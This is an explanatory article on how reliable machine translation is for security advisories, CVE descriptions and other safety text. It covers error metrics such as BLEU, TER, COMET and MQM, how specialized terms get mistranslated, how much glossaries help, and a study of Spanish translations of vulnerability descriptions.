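# How reliable machine translation is for safety and security information

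## What machine translation does and how its errors are counted

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text by software, with or without later correction by a person. Many readers receive it uncorrected. A server administrator in Brazil who reads little English uses a browser's translate button to learn about a flaw in a mail program. A patient goes home with care instructions that a nurse pasted into Google Translate. A regulator reads a foreign company's account of an accident only in machine translation. These readers have to act on the text but cannot check it against the original, because they cannot read the original language.

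Much writing about safety (freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system) and security (protection of a system against attack and misuse) appears in English first. A security advisory describes a weakness in software or hardware, what it affects and what to do about it. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the numbered public entry for one known vulnerability, with a short description in English. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is the flaw in the Log4j logging library that administrators around the world were patching in December 2021. An incident report is an account of a failure, attack or harm, filed so that others can act on it or learn from it. All three rely on technical terms, and advisories consist largely of instructions, so a single wrong word can change what the reader does.

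### How software produces a translation

A neural machine translation system is a neural network built only to translate. Developers train it on millions of source sentences paired with human translations. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent each word in its context. A decoder then produces the translation one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it uses the source sentence and the output so far to compute a probability for every word or fragment in its vocabulary, and adds a likely one.

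A large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind ChatGPT, translates the same way it produces any other text. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then to follow instructions. The user enters the source text and asks for a translation, and the model continues the text with one. An LLM can also revise its own drafts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, which was entered in all 23 translation directions of the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The system repeatedly prompts for a refined translation of each source passage, which produces a series of candidates. LLMs then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the translation.

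Neither design includes a step that guarantees the meaning is preserved. Both produce probable text, which is nearly always grammatical. When older systems failed on a sentence, they often garbled it, which warned the reader. A current system can lose a negation or translate a technical term in the wrong sense and still produce a smooth sentence. Professional translators can miss such errors too. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022), translators marked serious errors, and some of their disagreements arose because annotators had read only the fluent translation without checking the source.

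### Scores that software computes

Developers want to know whether a change improved their system, but they cannot pay translators to check every version. Instead, they use automatic metrics, which are scores that software computes, usually by measuring how similar the output is to a human translation of the same text, called a reference translation.

BLEU dates from 2002. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. The software finds what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. That gives four proportions, p1 to p4. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" seven times does not help. The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, multiplied by a brevity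 penalty (BP) for output that is too short:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but even human translators are unlikely to score 1. On about 500 sentences of news, one scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Papineni and colleagues designed the score for whole test sets and warned that it will often differ from human judgement on individual sentences.

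Translation Edit Rate (TER) is easier to picture. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined it as the smallest number of edits that would turn the output into the reference, relative to the reference's length:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the reference translations

An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the move of a run of words to another place, and all edits count equally. A lower score is better, and 0 means an exact match. Snover and colleagues acknowledged that the score can count legitimate differences in wording as errors, and gave an example in which a fluent output with almost the same meaning as the reference scores 31 percent. They proposed a variant called HTER, in which a person first edits the output until it is fluent and correct, and the software counts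 the edits against that corrected version. On 100 Arabic sentences translated into English by two systems from 2004, this cut the average rate from 49.6 to 33.5 percent, which means about a third of the apparent error was legitimate difference in wording.

COMET scores translations with a trained model instead of counting matching words. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) started with a multilingual language model that turns the source, the output and the reference into vectors (lists of numbers). They trained some versions to predict the score a human grader would give and others to rank translations as graders had. They then counted how often each metric preferred the same translation as human judges. For English into German, the best version of COMET reached a correlation of 0.427, or agreement on about 71 percent of the pairs, compared with 0.248 and about 62 percent for BLEU. This is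 a real improvement, but COMET still disagreed with the judges on more than a quarter of the pairs. Its scores also depend on whose judgements it was trained on. One version learned from 12,000 graded customer-support messages, which are very different from security advisories.

All of these scores are used on safety text today. In *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues list BLEU, TER and COMET among the metrics for the American weather service's translated products.

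### A dropped "not"

As an invented example, suppose the reference translation of one line in an advisory is the ten-word sentence "Users must not restart the server before installing the patch". One output omits the "not", and another keeps the meaning but changes the wording.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Users must restart the server before installing the patch | Do not reboot the server before you install the patch |
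| Effect on the reader | Does what the advisory forbids | None |
| Edits needed | 1 | 5 |
| TER (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0 |
| MQM penalty points (fewer is better) | 25 | 0 |

Output A needs one insertion, so its TER is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. Output B needs one insertion, one deletion and three substitutions, so its TER is 0.50. Output B's BLEU score is zero, because none of its four-word sequences occur in the reference and p4 is therefore zero. HTER would rank the two outputs correctly, since an editor would leave Output B unchanged. But Output A's HTER would still be only 0.10, the same as if it had one misspelled word.

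Over thousands of sentences such accidents partly cancel, and the metrics can rank systems tolerably well. That is no help to the administrator who has Output A on the screen. (COMET does not appear in the table because its score comes out of a trained network and cannot be worked by hand.)

### Marking errors by hand

The last row of the table comes from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which people mark each error by type and severity. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, introduced it as a common vocabulary for an industry in which every firm had its own checklist. They illustrate severity with the example above, in which misspelling "receive" matters less than omitting "not" from a critical instruction.

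The current version has seven groups of error, which *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists as terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. A terminology error is a specialized term rendered by a wrong, non-standard or inconsistent term. For severity, Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give four default levels with their penalty points:

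- Neutral, 0 points: a matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault.
- Minor, 1 point: limited impact on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major, 5 points: a serious effect on any of these, for instance through a significant change of meaning.
- Critical, 25 points: the whole text becomes unfit for its purpose, or there is a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

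The raw score is 100 minus the penalty points per hundred words. Under these weights, the dropped "not" is an omission of critical severity and adds 25 penalty points. Output B adds none, unless the vendor's glossary (its list of terms with approved translations) prescribes "restart" and a strict grader adds a point for "reboot".

A long text can score well despite a critical error because the penalty is divided by the word count. If an advisory of 1,000 words contained Output A but was otherwise perfect, it would score 97.5. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might demand 99.5, while a forum where users give each other technical help might accept 97.2. The advisory would meet the forum's standard but not the legal one. A 5,000-word manual with the same sentence and no other errors would score 99.5, which meets both. Many users of MQM therefore add a rule that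 one critical error fails the text whatever its total score. Without that rule, it is hard to see how a score could be trusted for safety information.

The weights are conventions. Under the defaults, the dropped "not" counts as much as 25 minor errors. It would count as much as 10 in the customer-support data that Rei and colleagues used, and as much as 30 at the European Parliament, according to the Directorate-General for Translation's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024). It would have counted as much as 5 in the largest MQM study of its time, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). That study left out the critical level because its definition often depends on context and the researchers expected graders to apply it subjectively. The choice is defensible for news articles, but it means that a reversed instruction counts the same as any other major error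 in the study's totals.

### What counts as critical

Al Sharou and Specia studied only critical errors, which they define as translations whose meaning departs so drastically from the source that they can mislead, with possible consequences for health, safety, legal position, reputation, religion or finances. For safety information, a critical error can be defined more narrowly as one that could lead to harm through what a reader does or fails to do. Such an error can arise when the system mistranslates, invents or omits something.

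Their taxonomy has seven categories: five from an earlier WMT task and two they added, one for instructions and one for errors that fit no other category. To test it, they took 100 English sentences from Wikipedia discussion comments and translated them into Chinese, Italian and Arabic with Google Translate, Bing and Systran between November 2021 and March 2022. Three translators per language marked whether each sentence contained a critical error and recorded the type of the first one they found. The last three columns below give the average number of sentences per hundred.

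| Category | Example from the study | Chinese | Italian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity added, lost or changed | A complaint about killing the planet becomes a wish that the planet kill "you" | 16.3 | 24.3 | 38.7 |
| Health or safety risk | "gerd" (acid reflux disease) becomes "root disease" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Named entity | "Rocky" becomes "rock" | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Negation or sentiment | "not serve pork" becomes "serve pork" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
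| Number, time, unit or date | "two and a half times" becomes "double" | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Instructions | "Can anyone help?" becomes "Can I help you?" | 7.3 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Other critical change | "beware of him" becomes "is aware of him" | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The dropped "not" belongs under negation, since the category for instructions expressly excludes reversals.

The translators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a critical error. Average kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.83 for Chinese, 0.75 for Italian and 0.71 for Arabic. They agreed less on the type of error, with averages of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.42 respectively. Training seems to have mattered. In Italian, kappa was 0.91 between the translator who attended the training session and the one who only asked for clarification, but 0.65 and 0.70 for the pairs that included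 the translator who worked from the written guidelines alone. The Chinese figure may be too high, because Al Sharou and Specia suspected that two of the translators had worked together. Agreement was low in the earlier WMT task, in which three professionals assessed each of 10,000 translations.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often advisories are mistranslated. Half of the sentences were chosen because they contained slang, misspellings, insults or other features known to trouble MT, and most of the errors the translators found involved toxicity. They found few errors involving negation, numbers or safety risks, the categories that matter most in a security notice. Those errors may also be the easiest to miss. The paper's example of a number error comes from Google's Arabic output, yet the Arabic annotators recorded no number errors.

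### What an error rate leaves out

An error rate depends on the unit in which errors are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes a critical error in one sentence in a hundred and that errors fall independently. The same system then has a 26 percent chance of making at least one critical error in a 30-sentence advisory, and an 87 percent chance in a 200-sentence manual. In practice errors cluster. Freitag and colleagues found that all the systems they tested had trouble with the same subset of documents. For a given error rate per sentence, clustering means that fewer documents contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Medical studies often count errors by section or by whole document, so their percentages cannot be compared with a rate per sentence.

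How severe an error must be to count can change a comparison just as much. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in machine and human translations of news from the 2020 WMT competition, without telling them which were which. For English into German, the best system received about twice as many points for minor errors as the best human translator (1.14 against 0.54 per segment, usually a sentence), but more than four times as many for major errors (0.94 against 0.22). A study that combined minor and major errors would understate the gap in major errors, which is the one that matters for safety.

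A system's error rate is informative only next to the human rate for the same language pair, because language pairs differ in difficulty. In the same data, the best system for English into German scored 2.02 penalty points per segment. For Chinese into English, the best system scored 5.03 and the better of two professional human translations scored 3.43, which is still more than the best system scored for German. The machines as a group collected 2.9 times the points of the human translators from English into German, and 1.5 times from Chinese into English. These are 2020 systems and should not stand for current ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), by the organisers of the competition, has the subtitle "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

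Finally, error counts vary between human graders. In the Chinese-to-English data, the most lenient of six trained graders averaged 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, although Freitag and colleagues had roughly balanced their workloads. Lommel and colleagues say a stable MQM score needs a sample of more than 200 sentences and regard scores for single sentences as close to meaningless, which is a problem for CVE descriptions that are only a sentence or two long. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, LLMs agreed with human annotators as well as the humans agreed with each other, so Lommel and colleagues' 2024 dismissal of generative AI for marking now looks too strong. However, agreement between the humans was often low, and it varied with the marking scheme, the language pair and the subject of the text.

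## Why specialized terms go wrong and what a glossary changes

A specialized term is useful because everyone in a field uses the same word for the same thing, so a translation that uses a different word can be understandable and still fail. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the example of a "pull request", a programmer's proposal to change shared code. Spanish-speaking developers also call it a "pull request" because their tools and documentation use that name. A general-purpose system may write "solicitud de extracción" ("extraction request"), which a developer can perhaps work out but will not find on the screen. An advisory that tells readers to change a setting has the same problem if the translation gives the setting a name the software does not use.

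### How terms fail

Security vocabulary is full of metaphors, and a system can take them literally. Hurd, Kramer-Gordon and Doran (2026), in *Securing Meaning*, list 19 English terms with what they call common mistranslations into Spanish. Six of them are:

| English term | Mistranslation | Literal meaning | Accepted in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall (a filter for network traffic) | pared de fuego | wall of fire | cortafuegos |
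| Phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) | pesca | fishing | phishing, suplantación de identidad |
| Botnet (hijacked computers under common control) | red de robots | network of robots | botnet |
| Rootkit (software that hides an intruder's control) | kit raíz | root kit | rootkit |
| Ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) | software de rescate | ransom software or rescue software | ransomware, rarely software de secuestro |
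| Backdoor (a hidden way into a system) | puerta trasera | back door | acceso oculto, puerta trasera |

Hurd and colleagues blame free MT tools in general. They do not say which systems made these errors or how often, so the table shows what can go wrong but gives no error rate. The table also mixes real errors with matters of taste. For "backdoor", "security operations center" and "advanced persistent threat", the wording they list as a mistranslation also appears among the correct terms.

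Translation systems misread the metaphors in "firewall" and "phishing." They also translate "botnet" and "rootkit," although Spanish-speaking specialists use the English words and the translations sound harmless or even comical. "Ransomware" is a newer term with two competing names in Spanish, and a system can add a third. Since "rescate" means both ransom and rescue, a reader could mistake "software de rescate" for something a victim should install.

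Acronyms that spell English words also cause trouble. LURE stands for Legacy URL Reputation Evasion, a way of getting a malicious link past filters, and HEAT stands for Highly Evasive Adaptive Threats. Hurd and colleagues warn that a system may translate them as the ordinary words "lure" and "heat".

Other failures are harder to spot because the output looks like normal technical prose. *TERMJUDGE* (2026), which introduces an automatic metric for terms, gives examples from English research talks on language technology that the open model EuroLLM-22B-Instruct translated into French. The model translated "retrieval", an everyday word that in this field means searching for relevant documents, as "récupération" (recovery) instead of "recherche". It translated "attention" as "auto-attention", the French for the narrower term "self-attention", so two terms merged into one. Some languages make a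 merger hard to avoid. For example, Chinese has one common word for both safety and security. The model also translated "dataset" as "jeu de données" in a talk that otherwise used "ensemble de données". Both are good French, but a reader who sees both may think they refer to different things.

### Where the errors come from

Many errors in terms come from a system's training data. In *Mitigating Language Barriers in Education*, Poláková, Popel and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of errors in Charles Translator, a neural machine translation system. They had adapted it in 2024 to translate Czech school exercises into Ukrainian, mainly for refugee children. Native Ukrainian speakers rated its output 7.8 out of 10 on average. Most errors were in the meaning of words, especially biology terms. Grammatical errors were less frequent and usually left the text understandable.

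The researchers found three causes. Some words appeared in the training data with the right translation, but only in other contexts, such as "přetvařovat se" (to dissimulate). Others, such as "schlamstnout" (to devour), never appeared there, and the system mistranslated them everywhere. A few Czech words have no exact Ukrainian equivalent, such as "ponrava", the larva of a certain group of beetles. Poláková and colleagues do not say how common each cause was. Their examples of the first two come from an exercise on Little Red Riding Hood, which is very different from a security notice.

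Still, all three seem likely in security text. "Worm", "shell" and "port" have non-technical meanings that are common in general writing. A name coined last week for a new attack is in no training data, and specialists writing in the target language may not have agreed on a word for it yet.

### Good general scores, less good terms

On general text, the best systems now compete with professional translators. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional linguists examine translations of 497 passages from the 2024 WMT competition. A person and seven leading systems had translated each passage from English into Russian. On a 100-point scale for accuracy, two systems scored higher than the human translation's 80.8. Dubformer scored 83.7 and Claude 3.5 scored 82.4. The human translation was still the most fluent, scoring 87.1 against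 Dubformer's 84.1.

The study also found that a quick evaluation misses many errors. The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translation of a passage and marked an average of 4.66 errors in it. WMT's own annotators had spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65, catching only 21 percent of the errors that the linguists found. Popov and colleagues also had a separate group follow WMT's procedure. That group took about 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors, so the annotators seem to matter more than the marking scheme.

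However, these results offer little guidance on specialized terms. Popov and colleagues count a wrong term as a mistranslation and give no separate figure for term errors. Their texts are fiction, news, social media posts and speech, and the systems are from 2024.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic score that ranks the entries in the 2026 competition, including newer systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle, averaging 13.3 over seven language pairs, while post-edited translations (those that a person had corrected) averaged 1.3 over six. Without human judgements, it is impossible to tell whether this reflects the quality of the translations or a bias in the scoring software.

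WMT (2026), which also runs a terminology competition, describes general systems as close to human quality for widely used languages, but calls the translation of scientific, technical and legal texts "still far from saturation".

### Measuring terms alone

The usual way to measure terms is to count how many match a glossary. This treats every legitimate alternative as an error. TermJudge, the metric that *TERMJUDGE* introduces, tries to separate the two. A term that matches the expected translation normally passes. If it differs, an LLM (GPT-4.1 mini) reads it in context and decides whether it is an error and, if so, which of 13 kinds. If it is not an error, the LLM decides whether the change of wording has a good reason, such as spelling out an acronym at its first mention. Each kind of error carries penalty points:

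| Points | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| 4 | A term left untranslated; a translation of something that should have stayed as it was; a wrong word inside a compound term; a compound whose structure the system misread |
| 3 | An invented literal translation; a general word instead of the term; wrong relations between the parts of a term |
| 1 | The established term for a neighbouring concept; a paraphrase; faulty syntax, grammar or style around the term; added, missing or invented content |

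These weights do not match the risk to readers. A translation that uses the correct term for a different thing loses one point, although someone who cannot read the original has almost no chance of noticing the error. An invented literal translation such as "pared de fuego", which at least looks odd, loses three. For safety information, the plain error rates are more useful than the scores.

Four open-weight LLMs with 8 to 22 billion parameters translated 34 research papers and 10 talks on language technology from English into French, and the researchers applied the metric to the translations. Without a glossary, the models used a wrong term in 11.7 percent of occurrences in the papers and 18.6 percent in the talks. These are small models, and the best systems of 2026 probably do better.

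The LLM judge also makes mistakes. The researchers compared it with human labels on 3,373 occurrences of terms in geoscience articles, which a system specially trained for that field had translated into French. The judge caught 61 percent of the errors, but 37 percent of the occurrences it flagged were correct according to the human annotators. It also accepted 40 of 65 invented literal translations, justifying one by calling it an established French term. The metric therefore probably undercounts literal errors like "pared de fuego". The human annotators, whose labels are more reliable, marked 11.0 percent of the occurrences in the geoscience articles as wrong terms.

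Studies that use MQM may undercount terminology errors too. The same researchers re-examined 50 English biomedical texts and their French translations, eight by machine and two by people, in which professional translators had already marked errors. Errors affected 21.7 percent of the translated terms, but only a fifth of those were labeled "terminology". The rest were labeled as accuracy, linguistic conventions or style. A low count under "terminology" is therefore weak evidence that the terms are right.

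### How a glossary is imposed

The simplest way to apply a glossary is to put the term pairs in the prompt. The user asks an LLM for a Spanish translation and adds that "firewall" must become "cortafuegos". The model usually uses the required term, but the prompt doesn't guarantee it.

Constrained output forces the software to use the prescribed terms. The decoder works on several partial translations at once, and the software accepts only finished ones that contain those terms. According to Liao and Melero, this makes translation slower and less fluent.

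Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Here each example consists of a source text, a glossary and a translation that follows the glossary. Liao and Melero worked with SalamandraTA, an open translation model with 7 billion parameters. They found that 47.5 percent of their examples were of little use, because the model used the prescribed terms even without the glossary. To test whether the model learned from the remaining examples, in which its own terms contradicted the glossary, they varied the share of these harder examples and kept the amount of training data fixed. When the terminology data contained no harder examples, the model used 78.7 percent of the prescribed terms in translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian. When it contained only harder examples, the model used 89.9 percent. The gain was largest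 for Russian, at 15.7 points, although the terminology data contained no Russian.

Developers can add automatic checks to any of these methods. The system that Liao and Melero entered in the 2026 WMT competition splits a document into chunks of about 500 words and finds the glossary terms in each one. The model receives only those entries and translates the chunk. A quality estimation program, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference, then picks out weak sentences for the model to revise. The software rejects a revision if it lowers the share of prescribed terms in the document. Without this check, the model tended to replace or delete required glossary terms when it revised the style.

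### How much a glossary helps

Participants in the WMT terminology competitions translate the same texts with no glossary, with a proper glossary, and with a list of translations for random words from those texts. The random list shows whether an improvement comes from help with technical terms or from any extra help.

A 2025 test set had English sentences to be translated into German, Spanish and Russian, each with its own list of prescribed terms. The two top-ranked systems used 99.1 and 98.2 percent of those terms. Small general models did much worse. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) tested 4-billion-parameter versions of models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and reports that they used roughly 40 to 55 percent of the prescribed technical terms, compared with 77 to 96 percent when the lists contained random words, mostly everyday ones. A system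 that handles ordinary vocabulary well can therefore still miss half the technical terms, even when it is given the correct translations.

The 2026 test was closer to real work. WMT supplied texts of about 2,000 words and one glossary for the whole collection, so most of the glossary's terms were irrelevant to any given text. The target languages were Polish (from English, on engineering and medicine) and Basque (from Spanish, on engineering), both of which change word endings a great deal. A second track replaced the glossary with sample translations and added financial texts from Chinese into English. The table gives Liao and Melero's figures for the share of prescribed terms used in the glossary track by the human reference and four of the eight leading systems among 22 entries.

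| Translation | English–Polish | Spanish–Basque | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| TaT | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| SalamandraTA | 93.2% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| CUNI-UFAL | 91.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |

Five of the eight leading systems outscored the human reference in Polish, but their terms were not necessarily better. A translator loses credit for departing from the glossary even with good reason, while a system gains credit for inserting a listed term where it does not fit. At this level, a difference of a point or two is no reason to prefer one system over another. Even at 95 percent, about one in 20 listed terms differs from the glossary.

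*Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) measured how much of the success came from the glossary, which these scores do not show. It used the same two collections of research papers and talks that TermJudge later scored. The first row below is the paper's count of terms that match the glossary exactly, as a range across the systems. The second is TermJudge's rate of wrong terms for the four models together.

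| | Papers, no glossary | Papers, glossary | Talks, no glossary | Talks, glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 78–80% | 85–89% | 70–74% | 78–90% |
| Wrong terms | 11.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% | 9.3% |

Just adding the relevant term pairs to the prompt removed half of the wrong terms in the talks and more than a quarter of those in the papers. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* raised the worry that a glossary also suppresses legitimate variation in wording. TermJudge's verdicts suggest that it does, but that the harm is smaller than the benefit.

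An organisation that relied on a general quality score would have missed the improvement. *TERMJUDGE* also scored the translations with CometKiwi, a quality estimation program, and compared each run without a glossary with each run with one. CometKiwi gave the higher score to the run without the glossary in 11 of 16 comparisons on the talks and 10 of 16 on the papers.

The results of a competition on translating English scientific texts into Turkish were less encouraging than the Polish scores. According to GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations with a glossary, but the models fell well behind human experts in following expert terminology.

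None of these tests used security advisories. A glossary would probably help there too, because the same mechanism applies, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### What a glossary cannot fix

A glossary doesn't help with terms it doesn't contain, and it usually won't contain the name of a new attack. Software can also miss a listed term. Liao and Melero acknowledge that the model never receives an entry if their software fails to match an inflected form in the text. Writers also shorten, reorder and abbreviate terms. In the English papers and talks, a search for the dictionary forms of listed terms would have missed about 15 percent of the occurrences that a more elaborate tool found. So the glossary helped most where the text used a term exactly as listed.

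The prescribed term also has to fit the sentence. A Polish noun takes different endings for different grammatical roles, so copying the listed form often produces bad grammar. Liao and Melero address this in training by pairing dictionary forms in the glossary with inflected forms in the translation. WMT included the grammar of terms in its evaluation plans for 2026 because counting only correct terms can reward a system for an ungrammatical sentence.

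Choosing the right sense is harder. Hurd and colleagues describe glossary entries as "generic, context-free replacement words". They recommend case-sensitive entries for acronyms, which would distinguish HEAT from "heat" in a warning about an overheating server. Capitals don't help with "key", because an entry that translates it as "clave" is right for a cryptographic key but wrong in "press any key", where Spanish needs "tecla". The model may ignore the entry in the second case, but then the choice of word again depends on the model rather than the glossary.

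A glossary can also erase distinctions. The Polish glossary in the 2026 competition gives "klapa bagażnika" for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a system that follows it must use the same term twice when translating "both the boot lid and the trunk lid". This is harmless because the English terms are synonyms, but merging two similar names for different valves in a manual would be harmful. In TermJudge's results, models merged different source terms slightly more often when they had a glossary.

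Finally, a glossary only controls how terms are translated. The advisory line that lost its "not" in the earlier example would still pass a glossary check, because "restart", "server" and "patch" are all translated correctly.

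## Security texts compared with human translations

Two studies compare machine translations of security text with professional translations of the same material. A Spanish study used only software to score translations of 7,514 vulnerability descriptions. In a much smaller Croatian study, a translator marked every error in the machine translation of a few pages from a NATO document.

### Vulnerability descriptions in Spanish

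Translators at Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute (INCIBE) translate CVE descriptions into Spanish by hand, and the institute publishes the results. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Machine Translators in Spanish Translation*, Román Martínez, Triana Robles and colleagues (2025) looked for a system that could take over some of this work and match INCIBE's technical style. They drew 7,514 descriptions from a database of 205,534 that ran to June 2024 and translated each with the free versions of DeepL, Google Translate, Bing Translator, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini).

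Scripts imitated a person copying and pasting text into each website. Both chatbots received the same short prompt, with instructions to translate each line independently and reply only with the translations. The prompt included no glossary and didn't mention security.

Román Martínez and colleagues scored the output against INCIBE's Spanish text with eight automatic metrics. BLEU, TER and COMET work as described earlier. GLEU is a variant of BLEU that also lowers the score when word sequences from the reference are missing. CHRF compares runs of characters, so a different word ending lowers the score only slightly. METEOR counts synonyms as matches, RIBES compares word order, and YiSi uses word vectors to compare meaning. The researchers reversed TER, so a higher score is better in every column.

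| | BLEU | GLEU | CHRF | METEOR | TER (reversed) | RIBES | YiSi | COMET | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.511 | 0.539 | 0.785 | 0.757 | 0.693 | 0.919 | 0.725 | 0.691 | 0.703 |
| Google Translate | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.782 | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.919 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| ChatGPT | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.775 | 0.751 | 0.695 | 0.921 | 0.716 | 0.681 | 0.696 |
| Bing | 0.442 | 0.480 | 0.763 | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.907 | 0.693 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
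| Copilot | 0.459 | 0.489 | 0.739 | 0.697 | 0.638 | 0.894 | 0.670 | 0.608 | 0.649 |

DeepL had the highest average score, but it was only 0.007 ahead of ChatGPT, which came third. Google had the best COMET score, and ChatGPT was slightly ahead on TER and word order. Most of the differences between systems are statistically significant, but with thousands of texts even trivial differences usually are. For example, DeepL's BLEU lead of 0.008 over Google is significant, but a reader probably wouldn't notice it.

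The paper concludes that dedicated translation systems beat generative AI, with average scores of 0.690 and 0.672. That conclusion depends on including Copilot in the generative AI average, because ChatGPT alone scored 0.696, higher than the average of the three dedicated systems.

Copilot's result may also be a poor measure of how well it translates. Descriptions that scored badly with one of the other four systems tended to score badly with the rest (correlations between 0.64 and 0.90), but Copilot's scores followed the others' much less closely (between 0.28 and 0.58). The researchers' script could not detect when Copilot had finished answering, so it waited for a fixed time and moved on. Some of Copilot's low scores could therefore come from truncated or misplaced answers, although the paper does not consider this.

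### Longer descriptions score lower

Román Martínez and colleagues split the sample at the median length of 236 characters, into 3,772 short descriptions and 3,742 long ones. Every system scored lower on all eight metrics for the long descriptions. The last two columns below show the average of the eight metrics for each half.

| | BLEU, short | BLEU, long | COMET, short | COMET, long | Average, short | Average, long |
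|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.527 | 0.495 | 0.733 | 0.649 | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| Google Translate | 0.524 | 0.483 | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.719 | 0.683 |
| ChatGPT | 0.511 | 0.489 | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.684 |
| Bing | 0.450 | 0.435 | 0.713 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.655 |
| Copilot | 0.470 | 0.448 | 0.644 | 0.573 | 0.661 | 0.638 |
| All five | 0.496 | 0.470 | 0.709 | 0.632 | 0.697 | 0.669 |

Google's score fell the most (0.036) and the two chatbots' scores fell the least (0.023 and 0.024), so ChatGPT moved slightly ahead of Google on long descriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that chatbots did well "especially for shorter, less technical descriptions".

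Long descriptions are often long because they contain conditions. The paper's example, CVE-2006-1056, is 606 characters long. The flaw affects Linux kernels before version 2.6.16.9 and the FreeBSD kernel, but only on certain AMD processors, which fail to save some registers unless an exception is pending. A translation that attaches one of these conditions to the wrong thing could lead an administrator to believe a vulnerable machine is safe.

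The lower scores don't prove that this happened. A longer text can be worded correctly in more ways, so it will usually resemble any one reference less. COMET fell by 0.077, which might indicate a real loss of meaning, but YiSi, which is also supposed to compare meaning, fell by only 0.019. Either way, the overall averages are probably somewhat higher than they would be for the full database, because the sampled descriptions average 261 characters and those in the full database average 356. The paper does not explain how the researchers chose the sample.

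### How far a good translation can be from the reference

The paper's short example, CVE-2006-0533, shows how much these scores depend on INCIBE's choice of words. The flaw lets remote attackers insert their own code into a web page of the hosting program cPanel. The Spanish text in INCIBE's *Vulnerabilidades*, its public database, has 24 words. Suppose a system produces the same sentence with three differences:

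| English | INCIBE | Invented alternative | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) vulnerability | Vulnerabilidad de XSS | Una vulnerabilidad de cross-site scripting (XSS) | 3 |
| script | secuencias de comandos | scripts | 3 |
| via the | a través del | mediante el | 3 |

A Spanish-speaking administrator would accept either version, and some would prefer the alternative because it spells out the abbreviation. The alternative's TER is 9 ÷ 24, or 0.375. If the researchers reversed TER by subtracting it from 1, this good translation scores 0.625, which is lower than the average of every system in the study. As with the dropped "not", a dangerous error can lower the score far less. Changing "remotos" (remote) to "locales" (local) in INCIBE's sentence gives a reversed TER of 0.96, but the reader may put off the patch because an attacker now seems to need access to the machine.

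Human translators also differ from each other. The American vulnerability database's page for the long example, NIST's *CVE-2006-1056*, has two Spanish versions of the description in its change history. One begins "Los kernel de Linux anteriores a 2.6.16.9" and the other "El kernel de Linux en versiones anteriores a 2.6.16.9", which mean the same thing. A system that matched one would lose points when scored against the other.

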